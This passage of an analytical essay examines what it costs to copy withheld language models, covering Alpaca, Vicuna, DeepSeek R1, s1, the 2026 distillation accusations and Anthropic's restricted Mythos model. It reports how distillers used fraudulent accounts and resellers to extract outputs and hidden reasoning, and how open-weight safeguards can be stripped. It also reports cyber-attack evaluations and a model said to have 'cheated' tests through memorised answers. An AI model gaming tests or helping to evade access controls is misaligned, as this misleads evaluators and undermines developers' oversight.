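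According to Ouyang and colleagues, the data and all the training runs, including experiments, cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent training GPT-3. The two main tuning runs for the largest model took 1.8% of GPT-3's training compute, or a little over $200,000 if the original run cost $12 million, as Cottier estimates. But a competitor with the same budget would still have lacked OpenAI's customers, who supplied about 80% of the prompts in the ranking data by trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT on the company's website.

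### A model that writes its own examples

In December 2022 a group led from the University of Washington showed how to do without most of the human writing. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, wrote 175 tasks, each with an instruction and a worked example, and had GPT-3 produce the rest in a repeated cycle:

1. They showed GPT-3 eight instructions, usually six of their own and two from earlier rounds, and had it add new ones.
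2. They had it sort out the classification tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence contains a grammatical error.
3. They had it write an example for each instruction. For classification tasks it produced the answer first and then a matching input, because otherwise most of the inputs tended to have the same answer.
4. They automatically discarded malformed examples and any instruction that was too similar to an existing one.

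The cycle produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 of the examples and found only 54% correct in every part. Tuning GPT-3 on them still raised its score on unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, compared with 40.8 for an early InstructGPT. The score measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. The untuned GPT-3 scored so low partly because it rambled and did not stop when its answer was complete, and examples with many mistakes were good enough to correct that.

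GPT-3 was learning from its own output, so the method did not yet copy a better model. But Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the answers with new ones from text-davinci-003, a later and stronger InstructGPT model, and people rated the resulting model about 10% better. This version was distillation and needed no contractors beyond those OpenAI had already paid.

### Alpaca and Vicuna

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to LLaMA, a family of base models Meta had just released to researchers. The team started from the same 175 tasks and had text-davinci-003 write both the new instructions and the answers. To save money, they asked for 20 instructions at a time and only one example of each, according to Stanford's notes on the code. The 52,000 examples cost less than $500, or under a cent each.

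The group then tuned the smallest LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, on these examples. This took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. They also found that Alpaca invented facts more often. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it had not been since 1974.

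The Stanford group restricted Alpaca to academic research because OpenAI's terms forbade customers to use its models' output to develop competitors, and LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use. The group published the data and the recipe, and asked Meta for guidance about releasing the weights. Taori and colleagues argued that the recipe was so simple that, once it was public, releasing the data, code and weights would add little risk. This is consistent with the case for withholding weights, because withholding them achieves little when anyone who already has LLaMA can rebuild the model so cheaply.

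Vicuna followed 17 days later. LMSYS, a group from Berkeley and other universities, collected about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT, rather than buying answers. It tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on them for about $300. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reports that GPT-4 graded both models' answers to 80 questions and gave Vicuna 92% of ChatGPT's total score. LMSYS called the test "fun and non-scientific" and noted that GPT-4 was poor at judging mathematics and code.

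LMSYS published Vicuna's weights for non-commercial use about a year after OpenAI's InstructGPT paper. OpenAI could not have prevented this by watching for suspicious customers, because ordinary users had already put the answers on the web.

### What the $600 left out

The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem* asked whether powerful models would remain a monopoly of large technology companies. It reported that the AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky saw Alpaca's low price as a threat to companies like OpenAI and expected similar projects. But the $600 covered only the examples and the tuning, because Meta had already paid to train the base model.

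Meta's paper *LLaMA* (2023) gives the chip time for the base model's final training run. At the $2.90 an hour that Google charged for an A100 in 2022, the full bill for Alpaca looks like this:

| Item | Who paid | A100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training LLaMA 7B | Meta | 82,432 | about $239,000 |
| Generating 52,000 examples | Stanford | – | under $500 |
| Tuning | Stanford | 24 | under $100 |

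Training the base model took about 3,400 times as much computing as tuning it, and cost about 400 times as much as Stanford's total spending on Alpaca. For Vicuna, the same calculation puts Meta's training cost at about $390,000, or 1,300 times the $300 that LMSYS spent on tuning. LMSYS's announcement listed LLaMA's GPU-hours next to the prices of Alpaca and Vicuna, so a close reader could have seen this gap.

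Even these figures are too low for a company starting from nothing. Meta used 2,048 A100s for about five months to develop four sizes of LLaMA. Meta's electricity estimate implies about six million GPU-hours, which would have cost over $17 million at the same price. The four final runs account for only 1.8 million of those hours. In Cottier's formula, this makes K about 3.4, higher than the 2 he assumed for a leading laboratory.

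The base model gave university groups a large head start. The version LMSYS used scored 46.9% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while GPT-3 scored 43.9% with more than ten times as many parameters. EleutherAI had never found enough chips to train a model of GPT-3's quality. A year later, a university group could start from a slightly better model and spend $300 training it further.

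Distillation therefore let Stanford and LMSYS avoid the cost of curating data, but they avoided the cost of compute only because Meta had released a base model. *Llama 2*, Meta's July 2023 paper on the next generation of models, puts the whole family's training at 3.3 million GPU-hours, or nearly $10 million at the same price, and notes that open release spares other companies that expense.

The same reasoning applies to models withheld today. An imitator only needs enough training to close the gap between the best publicly downloadable base model and the withheld one. If another company publishes a stronger base model, that gap shrinks without the imitator spending anything.

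### The False Promise

In the spring of 2023, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley tested how much of ChatGPT these projects had really copied (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023). They tuned GPT-2 and the two smaller LLaMA models on increasing amounts of ChatGPT's output, up to 150 million tokens. Most of the output was conversations from ShareGPT, public Discord channels and an existing research collection, so they too got it without using OpenAI's service.

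About 70 paid raters compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and judged the best copy's answer to be as good as ChatGPT's or better about 70% of the time. But on tests of knowledge and programming, the copies did no better than the untuned base models and sometimes did worse. Training them on more of ChatGPT's answers did not help.

The researchers also made a narrow dataset. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the manner of Natural Questions, a test of knowledge about subjects in Wikipedia. The scores on that test show how differently the two kinds of data worked:

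| Tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 similar questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the narrow data closed about a third of the gap with ChatGPT for the smaller model and nearly two thirds for the larger one, while training on the broad data widened it. Someone who wants one skill from a withheld model may therefore get much of it cheaply, which matters if the skill is dangerous.

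The broad data did teach style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA did the same 13% of the time, and the most heavily tuned copy did so 81% of the time. ChatGPT itself gave a list again 83% of the time when asked again. The copy also adopted ChatGPT's authoritative tone. When asked to compare two machine learning methods, it gave a well-organised answer that was entirely wrong.

Raters who lacked expertise or time to check often missed such errors, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern. This weakens the results reported for Alpaca and Vicuna, which both depended on general impressions of the answers. The people who judged Alpaca had also built it, although they did not know which answers were Alpaca's.

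Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in its original training, and that tuning mostly teaches it how to present what it knows. Their imitation data was around a thousand times smaller than the text used to train a base model, so it could hardly have supplied the missing facts. Larger base models, by contrast, scored steadily higher. They advised open developers to focus on building better base models. They also warned companies that a private dataset used to tune someone else's public model would be easy to imitate.

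The copies also acquired some of ChatGPT's caution, and those trained on more of its answers produced less toxic text. As with other open-weight models, though, users could remove it.

The researchers acknowledged that they had tested only simple imitation, with models of at most 13 billion parameters. They thought an imitator might do better by choosing its questions more cleverly, or by having the stronger model grade the weaker one's answers. They also noted that ChatGPT might have seen some of the test questions in training, which would make the gap look larger than it was.

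Later events have mostly qualified the finding rather than overturned it. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek made smaller models much better at mathematics by tuning them on worked solutions from its own reasoning model, which resembles the Berkeley group's success with narrow data. DeepSeek started from strong base models that Alibaba and Meta had published, so the advice about base models still held. Gudibande and colleagues had also thought that copying ChatGPT broadly would take an enormous and varied collection of answers, and they doubted that anyone could gather one. In 2026 some American developers accused rivals of trying to gather such a collection.

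### If the authors had to be paid

A base model's training text seems cheap because developers rarely pay the people who wrote it. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) used typing speeds and wages to estimate what it would cost to have people write the training text of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They found that the writing would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training.

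A rough calculation for GPT-3 shows where such large numbers come from. Its 300 billion tokens are about 225 billion words. Somebody typing 40 words a minute would need about 94 million hours to type them. At $4 an hour, that would cost $375 million, about 31 times Cottier's figure for the final training run. The typing speed and wage are only illustrative. The true value of the work would be higher, because the calculation allows no time for thinking, research or revision.

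Kandpal and Raffel are arguing about what developers owe writers. A competitor would spend far less than their figure, because it can collect the same public pages for very little. The cost of the writing would become a barrier only if courts or legislators made developers pay for text. Even then, anyone with a published base model would benefit from both the writing and the computation that went into it.

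Developers do, however, pay for examples that experts write to order. Zhu and Kang argue in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that newer training methods have made this work much more important. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Developers need difficult tasks with answers that a program can check, and often training environments, which are simulated workplaces or software systems where the model can act. Making these often takes specialists, whereas OpenAI chose InstructGPT's contractors mainly for their judgement about sensitive material.

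Zhu and Kang cite Bloomberg's report that Scale AI, which had supplied some of those contractors, took in about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025. These sums show how fast the market was growing, but they are weak evidence for the claim in their title. The 2025 figure was a forecast, and one supplier's revenue comes from many customers and projects, so it cannot be compared with the cost of compute for a single model.

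In *A Stargate for Data*, the blogger willdepue expects spending on data to pass $100 billion a year by 2030, as developers exhaust the free internet and turn to private archives and commissioned work. He writes that human experts already supply a large share of the hard tasks used in reinforcement learning. But he also expects trillions of dollars to go into compute, so data would not clearly be the larger expense even if he is right.

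Some of the money spent on data goes to chips. Idahl, in *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training*, cites reports that filtering text and generating new examples can make training six to nine times as efficient, well above Gundlach's guess that better text has made it two to four times as efficient since GPT-2. Idahl recommends that open projects use at least 80% of their computing for this work, partly because a good dataset stays useful after newer models have replaced the one it was made for.

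Data therefore probably makes up a growing share of a leading developer's spending, but compute still looks like the harder barrier for an imitator. A company may pay a specialist hundreds of dollars to write one difficult problem, then sell the trained model's answers for a few cents each. An imitator can buy those answers even though the problems and training environments stay on the company's own machines. To protect its investment, the company can show customers the answers but hide the reasoning that led to them.

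## Reasoning models: from OpenAI's hidden method to the distillation dispute of 2026

OpenAI began hiding its models' reasoning with o1, which it announced on 12 September 2024 and which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics exam for strong secondary school students, while GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 12%. Customers could use an early version, o1-preview, straight away. Just over four months later, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which scored about as well as o1 in mathematics.

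### What OpenAI held back

As with GPT-3, OpenAI withheld the weights, but this time it also described the method only in outline. Large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change approach when stuck. OpenAI did not name the algorithm or say how many problems or chips it had used. It published two charts in which accuracy rose steadily as the model was given more training compute or more time to reason. Competitors could learn from the charts that the approach worked and that more compute would probably improve the results further.

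OpenAI also withheld the reasoning behind every response, showing customers only the answer and a summary of that reasoning. Willison complained in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that developers had to pay for hidden text they couldn't read.

OpenAI gave a safety reason for hiding its models' raw reasoning. It wanted to check the reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating users, so it could not train the model to make that text presentable, and it did not want to show customers the text in that state. It also cited "competitive advantage". An imitator would want to train on long solutions to hard problems, including the false starts and corrections.

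### Learning from problems with checkable answers

If DeepSeek's account is right, it did not need OpenAI's hidden text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, which learned to reason by trial and error. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a base model it had trained itself, and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. An attempt earned a reward for a correct answer and another for keeping its reasoning and answer in the required format. The algorithm then compared each attempt with the others:

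Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and std(r) is the standard deviation of all 16 rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose all 16 attempts have the right format, four are correct and earn 1 each, and the other twelve earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 fail, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a base model that already solves hard problems some of the time.

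R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in 10,400 training steps, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work. DeepSeek gave it no examples of this behavior during reinforcement learning, though its base model, V3-Base, had been trained on a lot of worked mathematics and code.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from V3-Base with a few thousand cleaned-up examples and more reinforcement learning. It then collected about 805,000 examples for fine-tuning, which was followed by a last round of reinforcement learning. Roughly 600,000 of the examples were reasoning problems that an intermediate version of R1 had solved, and most of the others covered writing, translation and general questions. These steps improved conversation far more than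 mathematics. Between R1-Zero and R1, the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 24.7 to 87.6, while the AIME score rose only from 77.9 to 79.8.

The companies' own figures compare as follows:

| Test | o1-preview | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 44.6 | 74.4 | 79.8 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 85.5 | 94.8 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 73.3 | 77.3 | 71.5 |

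R1 led o1 by less than two problems on the 30-problem AIME set, and o1 was better at science. If rough equality in mathematics counts as reproducing o1, its protection period was a little over four months, shorter than GPT-2's.

DeepSeek still had to curate data, but it collected problems instead of paying experts to write out their reasoning. It used about 26,000 questions in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. It left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily mark them. For thousands of programming problems that lacked public test cases, an earlier DeepSeek model wrote candidate tests, and the team kept those that known correct solutions passed and faulty ones failed. DeepSeek concluded that the method needs hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers and enough compute, but not large-scale human annotation.

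### The bill for V3 and R1

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the cost of R1's base model, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for each H800, a version of NVIDIA's H100 made for the Chinese market.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
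| Tuning V3 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025 puts R1's additional training at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental rate. About 95% of the combined chip time therefore went into V3.

Both sums understate the cost of starting such a project from nothing. DeepSeek says the $5.576 million excludes earlier research and experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. Meta's LLaMA project used about 3.4 times as much computing as its final runs, and the same ratio would bring V3 to about $19 million, still without wages. The rent is also hypothetical, because DeepSeek had its own cluster of 2,048 H800s. A competitor would have to secure that many chips for almost two months.

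DeepSeek's official figure of 2.8 million GPU-hours for training V3 is at least consistent with the model's size. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that the training should take 2.5 million GPU-hours, or 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about nine times as much as GPT-3. The estimate relies on DeepSeek's own account of how much text it used, so it cannot rule out larger undisclosed runs. But if the figures are right, DeepSeek used a normal amount of compute to train its base model, whether or not it later distilled other companies' models.

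### A thousand good examples

DeepSeek published R1's weights and let users see its reasoning, so anyone could generate the kind of text that OpenAI had hidden. DeepSeek trained its own smaller models on 805,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. By the 6 × N × D rule, training a 32-billion-parameter model on them once takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/3,500 of the compute used to train V3.

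Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, showed that training on far fewer examples could be effective. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly from existing sets of competition and exam problems, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out its reasoning and answer for each. They removed badly formatted examples and any question that either of two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba could solve. They then selected 1,000 of the remaining questions across 50 fields, favouring those for which Gemini had reasoned at length.

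Tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost $27 at November 2026's list price. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7 to 50.0. The researchers raised it further, to 56.7, by inserting the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop reasoning, which made it continue and often correct itself.

| Model with 32 billion parameters | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 |
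|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before tuning | – | 26.7 |
| s1 | 1,000 from Gemini | 56.7 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 from R1 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek's distilled model | 800,000 from R1 | 72.6 |

Training on a thousand examples and using the "Wait" trick raised s1's score by 30 points. DeepSeek's model was trained on 800 times as many examples and scored 16 points higher than s1. Gemini itself scored 60.0, solving one more problem than s1.

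Only 53.6% of Gemini's answers in the set were correct, but *Self-Instruct* had also worked with examples that contained many errors. Choosing good questions mattered more than having correct answers. Sets of 1,000 chosen at random, or only for length or variety, gave AIME scores about 30 points lower on average, and training on all 59,000 examples was not substantially better than training on the chosen 1,000. Muennighoff and colleagues published their selection, so the next team did not have to repeat the work.

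As with Alpaca, another company, Alibaba, had paid for the base model. The thousand examples seem mainly to have taught the model to use what it already knew by reasoning for longer. The experiment also depended on Google, which let users of its model see the kind of reasoning that OpenAI hid. A company gains little protection from hiding its model's reasoning while another company shows similar text to its customers.

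### The accusations of 2026

By 2026 the argument was about whether Chinese companies had been collecting such examples on a very large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it said the companies had gone through resellers who spread requests over many accounts and mixed them with ordinary customers' traffic.

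Most of the requests involved programming, using software tools or reasoning. Anthropic said DeepSeek had also asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers, which would partly get round a developer's decision to hide that reasoning. Other requests had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning. The Berkeley researchers who tested imitations of ChatGPT had suggested in 2023 that this might work better than simple copying. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

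Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, account records and, in some cases, matching observations by other companies. It said it was highly confident in them, but it competes with the companies it accused and campaigns for restrictions on chip exports to China. It called distillation a legitimate method that developers routinely use on their own models, and did not object to the method itself. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins.

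OpenAI made a similar complaint to Congress the same month, and Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. Muennighoff and colleagues sent Gemini more than half that many questions for academic research, so volume alone is a poor sign of wrongdoing. Better signs are who sent the queries, whether they had permission and whether they disguised themselves.

In an April memo, the White House also accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns. According to TechRadar, the State Department sent a cable asking American diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. Lawfare's writers doubted that the government's plan would worry the Chinese laboratories much. In June Anthropic added Alibaba to the companies it had accused, alleging 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in just over six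 weeks.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies named the four companies Anthropic had accused, plus StepFun and Z.AI. They said the six had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They claimed that distillation was the "critical core" of the companies' development work, not a supplement to it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* remarked on the advisory's detail, since it listed the American models each company had used.

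DeepSeek's paper on R1 partly answers this. It states that V3-Base was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that DeepSeek did not deliberately add text generated by OpenAI's models in the last phase of that training. But it acknowledges that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. This statement covers only the base model. For the later tuning, the paper describes examples that came largely from DeepSeek's own models, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

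### The dates in the advisory

Some models on the agencies' detailed list are too recent to fit their case against DeepSeek. They say the company distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Yet the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September. Every Claude, Gemini and Grok model on the list is newer than the first R1. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are older. The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini", a name OpenAI did not use. It may mean GPT-4o mini, which is also older than R1.

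Later versions could explain part of this, because DeepSeek kept updating both models under the same names. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) describes V3-0324, from March 2025, by which time Claude 3.7 was available. A new R1 followed in May, V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. V3.2 came late enough to have used everything on the list. But if the agencies meant V3.2, they were wrong to say the activity ended in mid-2025, because neither GPT-5 nor Claude Sonnet 4.5 existed by then. Most likely, the agencies combined evidence about several versions and dated it carelessly.

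Even on that reading, the advisory's list does little to explain how DeepSeek caught up with o1. The agencies do not name o1 as a source, though evidence that DeepSeek distilled it in 2024 may exist elsewhere. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the only listed models that certainly existed before R1, were poor at the kind of mathematics in which R1 excelled. GPT-4o could have helped DeepSeek with conversation, general knowledge or the wording of questions, but it scored only 12% on the AIME, so it is unlikely to be the source of R1's score of almost 80%. R1-Zero had come within two points of R1 on that exam before any of the later tuning.

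The agencies also call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the true cost of data obtained by distillation. The figure does exclude data costs, as DeepSeek's report states. How much that matters depends on how much data DeepSeek obtained this way and what that data would have cost to acquire legitimately.

### How much of a model could the exchanges supply?

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 publication by the SCSP, a Washington think tank that studies technological competition with China, compiles Anthropic's accusations. It counts at least 44.8 million exchanges but notes that nobody has independently verified the numbers. They cover only Claude, so the companies may have taken more from other developers.

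To help show what such volumes could do, the table compares the number of exchanges with R1's 805,000 tuning examples, and their estimated total tokens with the 14.8 trillion used to train V3-Base. The estimate assumes that each exchange yielded 5,355 tokens, the average length of R1's tuning examples.

| Company | Alleged exchanges | Tokens, if 5,355 each | Share of V3-Base's training text | Multiple of R1's tuning examples |
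|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.8 billion | 0.005% | 0.2 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 18 billion | 0.1% | 4 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 70 billion | 0.5% | 16 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 154 billion | 1% | 36 |

None of these companies could have built a base model from what it allegedly took. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 7.5 trillion tokens of further base training for MiniMax-M1, an earlier MiniMax model. That is about a hundred times as much text as the alleged exchanges would contain. The model then went through three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 H800 GPUs, which cost $530,000.

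The volumes are much more significant for tuning. MiniMax's alleged total is 16 times the size of R1's whole tuning set, and s1 needed only a thousand examples to improve greatly. Even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, the smallest number in the table, could have made a real difference if the company chose them well. But the agencies say MiniMax also used Anthropic's coding program for its everyday software work, so some of the traffic may not have become training data.

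At an illustrative price of $15 per million output tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have cost about $12,000 and MiniMax's 13 million about $1 million. Adding $12,000 would barely change V3's cost. As with Alpaca, the imitator benefits mainly from avoiding the work of curation. Anthropic paid for the research and curation behind Claude, so it has good reason to object even if its competitors spent much more on chips than on Claude's answers.

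The agencies infer that distillation is the "core" from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but that inference is weak. Ten million exchanges may make up much of the tuning data and still be a tiny part of all the training data, and a company's efforts to disguise its purchases show only that it wants what it is buying. The claim could well be true of particular skills, such as programming with software tools, where examples are costly to make and the alleged traffic was heaviest. It is not convincing for the base models or for DeepSeek's first reasoning model.

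SCSP also thinks Chinese companies have made real engineering progress, but says that test scores alone cannot separate this progress from the effects of distillation. Its chart, based on an index from Epoch AI, shows the gap between the best American and Chinese models falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then growing to nine by November. Most of the narrowing came before or near the start of the period that the agencies describe, and the gap grew while the alleged campaigns continued. Distillation may still have helped, because the gap also depends on how fast American models improved. A clean test would be to train the same base model with and without the disputed examples, but only the accused companies could run it.

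Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, argued in the April memo that the distilled models' abilities might not hold up as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). MiniMax's quick switch to Anthropic's newest model suggests that a company relying on distillation needs continued access to keep up, although blocking its accounts cannot remove what an existing model has learned.

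Anthropic's main safety worry is that imitators copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. DeepSeek rates R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and acknowledges that users can remove it, as with other open-weight models. The danger from such removal would be the same if DeepSeek had developed every ability unaided. Distillation matters to this risk because it may make such a model available sooner.

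### What a paid service gives away

Alpaca and Vicuna had already shown that a chatbot's answers can serve as training examples. If customers can see how a reasoning model reached its answer, or get the model to reconstruct its reasoning, they can train on the worked solution too. Customers can also have the model grade another model's attempts, so a developer needs to hire fewer people to judge them.

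The countermeasures all have drawbacks for honest customers. Anthropic checks certain kinds of accounts more strictly, looks for large numbers of similar requests and shares what it finds with other companies. It is also working on ways to make answers less useful for training. The three agencies go further and recommend subtly altering the responses to suspected distillers. If the suspicion is wrong, a paying customer gets a worse answer without knowing it. Hiding the reasoning also hurts customers, though less, because they can't check how the model reached its conclusion.

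Such measures can make distillation slower and more expensive, but they cannot stop a competitor from training a model the way DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. That method required a strong base model, problems with checkable answers and some reason to believe it would work. OpenAI had provided that reason in its announcement.

If a developer sells access to a model, keeping the weights private is therefore not enough to withhold the curated data. To do that, the developer also has to restrict who may use the model and give up the income from everyone it turns away.

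## Claude Mythos Preview: withholding at frontier scale in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from almost all its customers. It had built the model for general use, but in a few weeks of testing the model found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers had not known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic judged that only the most skilled people were still better at finding such flaws and writing exploits, programs that take advantage of them.

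Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company limited access because it expected other developers, perhaps including less careful ones, to reach the same level soon, and wanted maintainers of important software to find and repair the flaws first. Eleven partners got access at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, although he had criticised OpenAI for hiding o1's reasoning.

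Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it could detect and block their most dangerous answers. According to the unofficial site mythos.one, it released two such models on 9 June. Anyone could use Fable 5, which passes high-risk requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, while trusted partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards in some fields. On 6 October Anthropic expanded its programme for security professionals, who can now apply for one of three levels of access, all of which include the newer Mythos 5.1. In six months the restriction had narrowed from a whole model to certain kinds of request, though the weights stayed private.

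### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

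AISI reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished six of ten attempts on the first network and three of ten on a second network that no model had completed before. A developer can therefore keep improving a withheld model after announcing it, and a rival that matches the first version may still be behind the newer one.

The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say how the model would perform against a well-defended network.

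### The first rivals

OpenAI released a rival model, GPT-5.5, 16 days later, on 23 April. The Decoder reports that it finished the 32-step attack in two of ten attempts, though AISI later gave the figure as three. The difference means little with so few attempts, because a model that succeeds 30% of the time will finish two or fewer out of ten about 38% of the time. OpenAI kept GPT-5.5's weights private, so the protection period continued, but Anthropic was no longer the only company deciding who could use a model this capable.

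The candidates for a downloadable equivalent came from China. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July, and AISI tested it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well below the leading closed models at both writing exploits and attacking "The Last Ones".

Z.ai, which sponsored the computing for GLM-130B in 2022 under the name Zhipu.AI, came closer with GLM-5.3, announced on 14 August. The company held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners examined the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That puts the release at the end of August, nearly five months after Anthropic's announcement.

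Two tests allow a comparison. CyberGym measures how well a model finds flaws, and ExploitBench measures how well it exploits flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 83.1% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 56 of 410 attempts | 50 of 410 attempts |

The CyberGym scores come from DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* and Z.ai's *GLM-5.3*. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran the ExploitBench comparison itself. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in presenting open rivals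 as dangerous, though here it also had to concede that its head start was over.

Benchmark results give good reason to doubt that the match was complete. CyberGym now barely separates the best models. In Z.ai's own table, Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an August version of DeepSeek's V4-Pro all score within 1.2 points of GLM-5.3, so DeepSeek may have reached that level first on this test. On ExploitGym, a harder test, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 293 of 869 tasks in six hours and GLM-5.3 solved 130.

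Memorisation may also have helped. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios. Memorised code contributed to most of its successes. A model may reproduce the location of a flaw in a published program from its training data, but this doesn't help with software that wasn't in that data.

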